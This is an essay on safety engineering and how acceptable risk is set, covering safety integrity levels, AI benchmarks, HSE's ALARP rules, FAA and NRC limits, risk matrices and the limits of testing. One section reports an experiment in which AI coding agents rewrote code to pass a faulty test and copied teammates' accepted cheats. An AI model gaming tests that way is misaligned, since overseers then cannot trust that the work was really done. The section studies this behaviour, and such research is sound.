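Suppose the reactor overheats once in ten years, each overheating would kill someone without a shutdown, and the owners will accept one such death in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 overheatings, a probability of 0.0005, which requires SIL 3. An engineer who assumes that the two channels fail independently will calculate a probability of 0.0001 and approve the system. If 10 percent of failures affect both channels, the actual probability is 0.0011, which meets only SIL 2 and would result in a death about every 9,000 years.

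These probabilities count dangerous failures but not needless trips, so the SIL measures only the kind of reliability that protects people nearby.

Systematic failures are harder to fit into the table, since nobody can measure how often a specification will turn out to be wrong. IEC 61508 deals with them by requiring stricter development methods at higher levels, such as more thorough reviews and more independent assessors. Stricter methods probably leave fewer mistakes, but nobody knows whether SIL 4 methods leave a tenth as many as SIL 3 methods. Testing to establish such low failure rates would take impractically long.

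A safety integrity level (SIL) also applies only to a function that somebody has specified. On the Mars Polar Lander, the function "shut off the engines when the sensors report a landing" could have met SIL 4, and the lander would still have crashed.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to apply this approach to AI. Their model is the nuclear power station, which has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the station's safety target. The other two mainly make emergency shutdowns rarer, since these are expensive and can be complicated to carry out. Similarly, an AI system could do the difficult work while a simple, conventional guard prevents the worst outcomes. Engineers would then need to thoroughly understand only the guard.

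This works when a simple instrument can detect the danger, as a thermometer does for the reactor. No comparable instrument can detect bad medical advice from a chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards would themselves need AI to make sense of their surroundings, and such a guard can make the same mistakes as the system it guards.

### Benchmark scores describe components

AI developers usually evaluate a model with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that this repeats the mistake of confusing reliability with safety. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two groups.) In their view, scores for accuracy, fairness, robustness and even "safety" describe a component. Good scores are necessary for responsible design, but they don't show that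 the hospital, court or company using the model is safe.

Their reason is that safety is an emergent property, meaning one that arises from the interactions among a system's parts and is much easier to describe for the whole than for any part alone. For example, the distance between two aircraft is not a property of either one, and an inspector who examined both in their hangars could not tell whether they would come too close to each other.

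One example is a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped. The developers had worried about bias but didn't notice that their choice of measure had introduced it.

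Kroll and colleagues argue that calling a large general-purpose model one component merely hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions in it. This is their reply to developers who might say that such a model does so much by itself that it is practically the system. Their argument seems right about good benchmark scores, but bad scores are more informative than it suggests. A model that readily explains how to poison people is dangerous in almost any product open to the public, and a benchmark can reveal this.

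Their own remedies are organisational, and include protected critics inside companies, records that trace each design decision, and incentives that don't punish people for reporting bad news. The evidence for these is also incomplete, as they partly concede. They note that appointing an official devil's advocate has had limited effects in experiments, and that it is still an empirical question whether documentation reduces risk. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, which many AI safety researchers would dispute. Those researchers worry about a model that pursues its own goals. Such a model could exploit weaknesses in the organisation around it.

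### Right once and right every time

The usual benchmark score leaves a lot out even as a measure of reliability, because it measures how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions consistently. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, started with 136 questions that at least three out of four people had solved. They wrote three variants of each, keeping the logic but changing details such as names or layout, for a total of 544 questions. Each model answered every question six times.

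From these answers, they estimated the probability that a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 out of 16. The last column below shows what that probability would be if every try were independent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Wrong on all four tries at one version | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.1% | 92.4% | 70% |
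| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.0% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 5.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The 6.6-point gap between 97.8 and 91.2 percent widens to 29 points when a model has to be right every time. An automated process that calls a model hundreds of times a day depends on something closer to this stricter measure.

All four models did better on 16 tries than they would have if their mistakes were independent, because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. This clustering also makes copies of a model less useful as backups. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on a single try 2.2 percent of the time and wrong on all four tries 2.1 percent of the time. If the tries were independent, all four would be wrong about once in four million times. Three extra copies would therefore have been almost no help on these questions, even with a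 perfect judge to pick out any correct answer.

Different models also make the same mistakes. In one set of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower than these. The selection probably also exaggerates how much models' mistakes overlap. Another AI model graded the answers. People solved 90.8 percent of the original questions on one try each, a lower share than the best models did, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row.

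These scores measure reliability and not safety, because miscounting mugs harms nobody. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they think models shouldn't refuse such harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6 percent of tries, which lowered its 16-try score by 4.4 points. That scoring is fair in a test of reliability, but a safety engineer would distinguish refusals from wrong answers. A refusal is like a protective system shutting down a machine needlessly, while a confident wrong answer is closer to the system failing to shut it down when it should.

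### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Kelly and colleagues tested models one at a time, but companies increasingly deploy them as agents, which use tools and work with little supervision, often in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

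Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, both would cheat in about 0.5 percent of cases. If the second agent saw the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat in about 6.6 percent of cases, by a rough calculation from Vaid's figures. Here the agents fail together because they communicate, as well as because they have identical weights.

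In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and was an extremely reliable component, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop the cheating. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway, possibly because they had learned a working method from it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which would change the system without making any agent or reviewer more reliable.

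Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Agents could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

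Cheating did not always spread. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and ran about four-fifths of the agents on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results show that a test of one agent can badly mispredict how a team will behave, but not how often real teams go wrong.

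Vaid's experiments also give some support to developers who concentrate on the model itself. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another team that found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved more safely than any of the OpenAI models in these experiments, although it ranked only twelfth of 18 for consistency in Kelly and colleagues' test. The automated check accepted whatever passed the visible tests, so by that measure all 84 honest reports were failures.

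## Who decides which losses are unacceptable?

Tests can show how often a machine meets its specification, and accident records can show how many people it has killed, but neither can settle whether that number of deaths is acceptable. Suppose a hospital manager and a patient's widow both accept an estimate that an infusion pump causes two deaths per million infusions. The manager thinks the pump is safe enough, because setting the flow by hand would kill more patients. The widow disagrees, because a pump with dose limits would have cost only a little more. More data might change the estimate slightly, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already accept the same estimate.

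William Lowrance argued in his 1976 book, *Of Acceptable Risk*, that measuring a risk is scientific work, while judging whether it is acceptable is a matter of values and politics. A thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable, so measurement alone cannot establish that it is safe.

### Choosing the losses

Deciding which losses are unacceptable starts with listing them, before anyone discusses numbers. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with this list and covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The analyst identifies the stakeholders, finds out what each values, and restates each value as a loss. For a usable definition of "safe", someone then has to rank the losses, set a limit for each, and record who agreed.

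A person or a language model drafting the list of stakeholders can easily leave out people who aren't involved in the analysis. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) describes a check for this. The analyst sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. The result for the infusion pump might look like this, with a chemical plant's neighbour added for contrast.

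| Stakeholder | Values | Loss | Exposed to physical harm? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Recovery | Death or injury from a wrong dose | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Nurse | Patients' health, a career | Blame for a mistake that a bad screen invited | No | Yes | Seldom |
| Hospital | Treating many patients affordably | A lawsuit, a closed ward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Sales, reputation | A recall | No | Yes | Yes |
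| Chemical plant's neighbour | Health, a home | Death, injury or evacuation | Yes | Little | No |

If nobody writes down that nurses value their careers, "blame for a mistake" is never listed as a loss, and no one looks for the hazards that lead to it.

Stakeholders tend to skip ranking the losses because it is unpleasant to say which one is worse. Tight dose limits on a drug pump prevent overdoses but can also delay an urgent treatment. If the hospital and the manufacturer don't decide which of these is worse, the programmer who sets the dose limit will decide for them, probably without noticing. A written record of the ranking is most useful after an accident, when the people involved have reasons to remember the agreement differently.

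The procedure doesn't determine where to set the limits, so the stakeholders need some basis for judging one level of risk acceptable and a higher one unacceptable.

### Risks that people already live with

The electrical engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, looked for the limit in people's behaviour. Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should reveal how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr estimated both for several activities and drew three tentative conclusions:

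- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
- The acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial may be eight times as dangerous.

Other people often cited these results as if they were laws of behaviour. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) refitted the curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8, so doubling the benefit would justify only about 3.5 times the risk. The curve for involuntary activities had four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, the power was about six, and doubling the benefit would justify about 64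 times the risk. The two new curves also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk was not fixed at 1,000 or any other value.

The points themselves were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American by estimating how much of the economy depended on it. Otway and Cohen used utilities' sales and got about $100, but they didn't claim their method was better.

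They accepted that people care whether a risk is voluntary, but doubted that anyone could measure how much this way. A more basic problem is that accident records show what people put up with, which may differ from what they would have agreed to. The people in Starr's data may have misjudged the risks or had no alternative.

### Asking people what they accept

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. This casts doubt on Starr's method, which assumes that society has already adjusted risks to an acceptable level.

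The participants also saw little systematic relationship between the current risks of these activities and their benefits. When the researchers adjusted the risks to levels the participants would accept, risk rose with benefit. So the participants seem to have agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but to have doubted that current risks followed this pattern.

Using surveys to set limits has its own problems. Members of one civic organisation may not think like the rest of the public, and a participant who asks for safer aircraft doesn't have to pay the higher fare. Surveys are better evidence that people object to a risk than of the exact level they would accept.

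### Comparing a system with what it replaces

Another possible limit is the number of deaths caused by whatever the new system replaces. A pump that kills two patients per million is an improvement if the old method killed five. The biologist Joshua Lederberg thought Starr was using deaths from fossil-fuel power as a target for nuclear plants. Starr denied this in a letter from UCLA (1970), saying he meant the comparison to show that a company protecting an expensive power station may need stricter safety than the public would demand.

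A comparison of this kind assumes that the old death toll was acceptable. It can also hide a change in who dies. If a nuclear plant replaced a coal plant and the expected number of deaths stayed the same, some of the risk would shift from miners to people living near the reactor.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, measures improvements to an existing plant against the present situation. For a new plant, it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice. A builder therefore can't justify a mediocre design by comparing it with a worse old plant.

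### Weighing cost against benefit

None of these methods includes the price of making a system safer. To compare that price with the lives saved, regulators need a dollar value for preventing a death. Economists often estimate it from wages, as The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains. American workers earn an average of about $61 more a year for taking on a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident. Among 100,000 such workers, one would die each year and the extra pay would total $6.1 million, so regulators can value preventing a death at $6.1 million.

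This figure has some of the same weaknesses as Starr's curves, because wages reflect what workers accepted given the jobs on offer. Pay also depends on many things besides danger. Otway and Cohen noted that in the American coal industry of 1967, larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had more accidents.

British law also weighs cost against benefit, but it favours safety. The main precedent is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal considered whether securing the road's roof and sides would have been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".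 Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases.

From this case comes the rule that companies must reduce risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain. Its usual name is ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected cost of the deaths is

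20 deaths × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 per year × 25 years = £6,684.

The same calculation for the injuries gives the rest of the total.

| Harm from the explosion | People | Value per person | Expected cost over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
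| Total | | | £9,283 |

If costs only had to match benefits, the owner could refuse to spend more than £9,283 on eliminating the risk of explosion. HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, so the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

Suppose a measure that would eliminate the risk costs £200,000, about 22 times the benefit. That exceeds the disproportion factor, but HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this isn't a compelling reason to refuse. If explosions were really three times as likely, the ceiling would be about £280,000 and the owner would have to pay for the measure.

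(The values date from 2003. Pipeline operators updated theirs in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).)

HSE has no formula for how far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate, but it limits how companies can use cost-benefit analysis. A company can't use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. It also can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE doesn't consider the size or finances of the business. Among the options whose costs aren't grossly disproportionate, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

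The rule is weaker on whether an activity should go ahead at all. HSE says it couldn't reject a dangerous design that was essential to a business, and could only ask how to make the design less dangerous. It expects such cases to be rare.

### People who bear the risk but not the gain

A sum of costs and benefits also leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. The total might look equally good for an infusion pump and a chemical plant. But the patient on the pump takes a risk and receives the drug, while the plant's neighbours take a risk so that its owners can make a profit and its customers can buy paint.

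Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, instead presumes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Without exceptions, this right would forbid nearly everything, including driving to work. Hansson therefore allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel. The plant's neighbours would need a comparable advantage of their own, however large the profit to someone else.

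A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that the gains and losses even out, because people who lose from one plant gain from the many others they live far from. That may be true if the plants are scattered, but not if they are all built in the same cheap part of town.

Hansson's approach doesn't produce a number, and someone still has to judge what is fair. It seems most useful as a test that a project must pass in addition to the usual calculation. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis* similarly presents its procedure as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis.

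### Where the technologist's job ends

If a limit depends on values, engineers have no special authority to set it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) attributes this view to Starr. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and that it was a sign of autocracy when experts also made the decision. In the letter to Lederberg, Starr likewise denies having tried to set or advocate any social criteria. Yet in 1981 Starr proposed upper and lower risk limits for nuclear power plants, which went beyond estimating risk, though not as far as making the decision.

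The usual objection to Starr's division of labour is that the estimates already contain value judgements. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives an example of how this happens. A chemical raises the lung cancer rate among 1,000 exposed people from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. That means five extra cases, but chance alone can easily move the count by ten, so no study of these people could detect the effect.

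An analyst who counts only proven harms will report no extra cases, while a colleague who gives weight to suggestive evidence, such as animal experiments, might report five. Neither has misread the data, and which number they should report depends on whether it is worse to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm. Hansson compares this to someone who has checked a revolver and is sure it is empty, but still objects when another person points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger.

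Value judgements also enter when analysts add harms together. If risk is the expected value of harm, one accident that kills ten people is as bad as ten accidents that kill one person each. HSE thinks society is more averse to the single large accident and wants companies to take this into account. Starr described a way of valuing harm under which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. An analyst who just multiplies each harm by its probability and adds the results has rejected both ideas, and a reader who sees only "two deaths per million" can't tell that the analyst made this choice.

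The rates used to discount future costs and benefits also matter. HSE lets companies discount future safety benefits by at most 1.5 percent a year but requires them to discount future costs by at least 3.5 percent. A pound of benefit 25 years from now therefore counts as at least 69 pence today, and a pound of cost as at most 42 pence.

Starr's division of labour still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. Analysts can't avoid such choices, but they can state them openly enough for someone else to change them and redo the calculation. HSE's example does this fairly well, since anyone who thinks £1,336,800 is too low a value for a life can put in another figure.

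### How the decision is shared

No single group decides. In Britain, Parliament imposed the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and the courts ultimately decide what it requires, but they have given little guidance. HSE knows of no authoritative ruling on whether the disproportion factor should rise with the risk, or on whether companies must consider public dread of a hazard, so it relies on its own reading of the law.

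HSE's inspectors seldom need a calculation, because they mostly compare what a company does with accepted good practice, much of which comes from official codes, guidance and standards. The committee that wrote a standard has already weighed cost against risk for every company that follows it. Companies still choose the design and do the first assessment. HSE warns them that a practice isn't necessarily good just because the whole industry follows it.

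Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies have to show that they meet it. Several industries got their limits late, often after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves, which Khlaaf and West consider undemocratic.

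Stakeholders can still disagree, sometimes because protecting one group endangers another. Builders put up scaffold fans, sloping screens that catch falling objects before they hit passers-by, but the scaffolders who install them could fall. HSE expects the builder to reduce both risks, and to leave the fans out if the remaining danger to the scaffolders would be greater than the danger to the public. This gives no extra weight to the passers-by, although the scaffolders chose their job and get paid for it. If Starr was right about voluntary risk, much of the public might weigh the two differently.

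Rules of this kind cannot settle every dispute. In the 1970s, two risk assessments of a liquefied natural gas terminal planned for Oxnard, California, rated the danger as extremely low or negligible. The responsible federal agency approved the terminal in 1977. But the city had hired its own consultants, who combined assumptions and results from the earlier studies and calculated about 5.7 expected deaths a year. Both sides now had a number to cite, and the argument moved to the state legislature, which passed a law keeping such terminals away from populated areas. The Oxnard terminal was never built.

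## How is acceptable risk put into numbers?

California's law kept gas terminals away from people, so nobody had to decide how much risk those people should accept. Regulators who allow a dangerous activity near people usually need a safety threshold, the level of risk above which they judge a system unsafe. Standards call this a risk acceptance criterion. A threshold needs a number and a unit, such as deaths per person per year or crews lost per mission. The choice of unit can make the same system look safe or dangerous.

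### The yearly risk to one person

Britain's limits on risk began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the idea to other industries, with three bands for a person's yearly risk of death.

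| Band | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity changes or stops, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company reduces the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

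HSE justifies the lowest limit by comparing it with everyday risks. A person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and electricity kills about one person in a million each year. The upper limits come more from negotiation. HSE first suggested 1 in 1,000 for nuclear workers and made the public's limit ten times stricter. It says both reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control.

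HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, so a building firm 20 times as deadly as the average would still have been within the limit. In practice, the main constraint on firms is the duty to keep reducing risk. HSE (2025) is moving the framework to its website but doesn't intend to change the principles. The framework is also still central to the decisions of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR.

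### Many deaths at once

A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people a single accident can kill. Suppose 100,000 people live around a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident there. Each person's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. The average for the whole group is 0.1 deaths a year, which could mean one death every ten years or an explosion every 500 years that kills 50 people.

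To tell these cases apart, engineers use an F-N curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE's limit for a major industrial site is one accident killing 50 or more people per 5,000 years. The plant with the explosions exceeds this limit tenfold, although no neighbour's individual risk is unacceptable.

Extending this limit to other death tolls requires another value judgement. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, the limit for an accident at the plant that kills 500 or more people is once in 50,000 years. If it must be 100 times as rare, because people are especially averse to the largest disasters, the limit is once in 500,000 years.

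The figure for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a benchmark for other sites. It warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of danger, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

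### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets limits for individual failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all flight controls.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
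| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the last figure to British regulators' work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10 percent of these resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

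1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

Dividing the limit in advance is one answer to the problem of many small risks that Clemens described, but it depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the total risk the British regulators had in mind.

The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what the figure means for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A particular catastrophic failure would have about a 10 percent chance of happening in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, about ten such failures would be expected.

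The FAA doesn't treat these numbers as goals for the accident rate, or accept a calculation as sufficient proof. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The calculation leaves out human error because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate its probability. If the crew is expected to recognise a warning and have time to respond, the analysis assumes that they respond correctly.

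The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, including the ban on single failures, but it can't show how much the figures contribute.

### Per hour or per trip

NASA sets its limit per mission. For the commercial capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it requires a probability of losing the crew of at most 1 in 270 over a 210-day mission. (The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.)

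A 210-day mission lasts 5,040 hours, so the limit works out at about 7 in 10 million per hour. By that measure, the capsule is slightly safer than the airliners of Concorde's time, which had one severe accident per million hours. But a passenger on a two-and-a-half-hour flight had a risk of about 1 in 400,000, so a trip in the capsule may be about 1,500 times as dangerous. The hourly figure is misleading because the capsule spends most of the mission docked to the station, while much of the danger comes during launch and return.

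Aircraft have a milder form of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that dangerous failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than one per hour. Likewise, if a failure matters only during landing, the FAA doesn't let manufacturers average its probability over the whole flight.

### A share of the risk people already face

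Other limits have no fixed number and depend on a baseline. In June 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a policy that people near nuclear plants should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. The NRC defined this with two goals:

- For an average person near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
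- For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

If about 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. That is 1/200 of HSE's upper limit for the public, but HSE's limit marks where risk becomes intolerable, and companies must usually do much better. The NRC's goals were not regulations, though they influenced its decisions about when to require improvements at existing plants. Many people in the industry thought 1 percent was more appropriate than the 0.1 percent the NRC chose.

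The European railway standard EN 50126 describes two other relative limits. One is the French rule GAMAB, which requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This rule has the same weaknesses as any comparison with the system being replaced, and it cannot be applied to a system with no predecessor.

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate at the safest age, between about 5 and 15 years old. The standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 per year and lets a new system add at most 5 percent, which gives a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year. MEM can therefore cover a completely new system. But relative limits allow more risk when the baseline is worse, so a country with deadlier roads could run more dangerous reactors and still meet the American goal.

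A limit is also only as useful as the risk estimate compared with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group often critical of nuclear safety, gives the example of two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at the newer plant, Watts Bar, as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. A plant could pass or fail a limit depending on which calculation its owner used.

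### Risk matrices

When engineers have only rough estimates, they often use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as "high" or "acceptable". MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix with four ratings, and the FAA's table is in effect a matrix with two, acceptable and unacceptable.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a well-known criticism in 2008, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The FAA's limits can illustrate both problems. A catastrophic failure that kills 10 people has the same limit as one that kills 300. Now compare two failures with these invented figures:

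| Failure | Deaths if it happens | Probability per flight hour | Expected deaths per billion flight hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 3 | 1 in 10 million | 300 | Passes |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 100 | Fails |

The FAA could reply that it deliberately treats the loss of an aircraft as worse than the same number of deaths spread over several accidents. That defence is reasonable if a matrix's designers chose that priority, but many matrices have boundaries that were set without such a reason. Cox also found that when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, as they often are, a matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance.

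Two analysts can also put the same hazard in different cells of a risk matrix, because words such as "remote" and "serious" leave room for judgement. A matrix is still a quick way to separate trivial hazards from grave ones, but it works poorly for choosing between hazards in neighbouring cells or deciding where money would save the most lives.

### What failure-free testing can show

Once a regulator has set a limit, someone has to show that the system meets it. The most direct method is to run the system and count failures. Suppose it runs for T hours without any. By the reliability formula for a constant failure rate λ, the probability of such a good result is exp(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

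exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T.

The same formula works for uses of a device, or for a driverless car's miles, instead of hours. To show that an infusion pump kills at most two patients per million infusions, hospitals would need about 1.5 million infusions without a death caused by the pump. If one patient died, they would need about 2.4 million in total. A pump exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the first test, so only a considerably safer one is likely to pass.

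| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row shows the limit for catastrophic aircraft failures. Even these times are valid only if the tests resemble real use and nobody changes the system in the meantime.

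In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and use the falling failure rate to predict the reliability of the corrected program. They applied such a model to data from six programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

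Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing faults improves reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In tests of one command and control system, increasing the total running time nearly twelvefold increased the estimated time between failures only 3.6-fold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

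Another possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. In an experiment by Leveson and John Knight, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A more reliable set of versions might do better, but showing that its versions almost never fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

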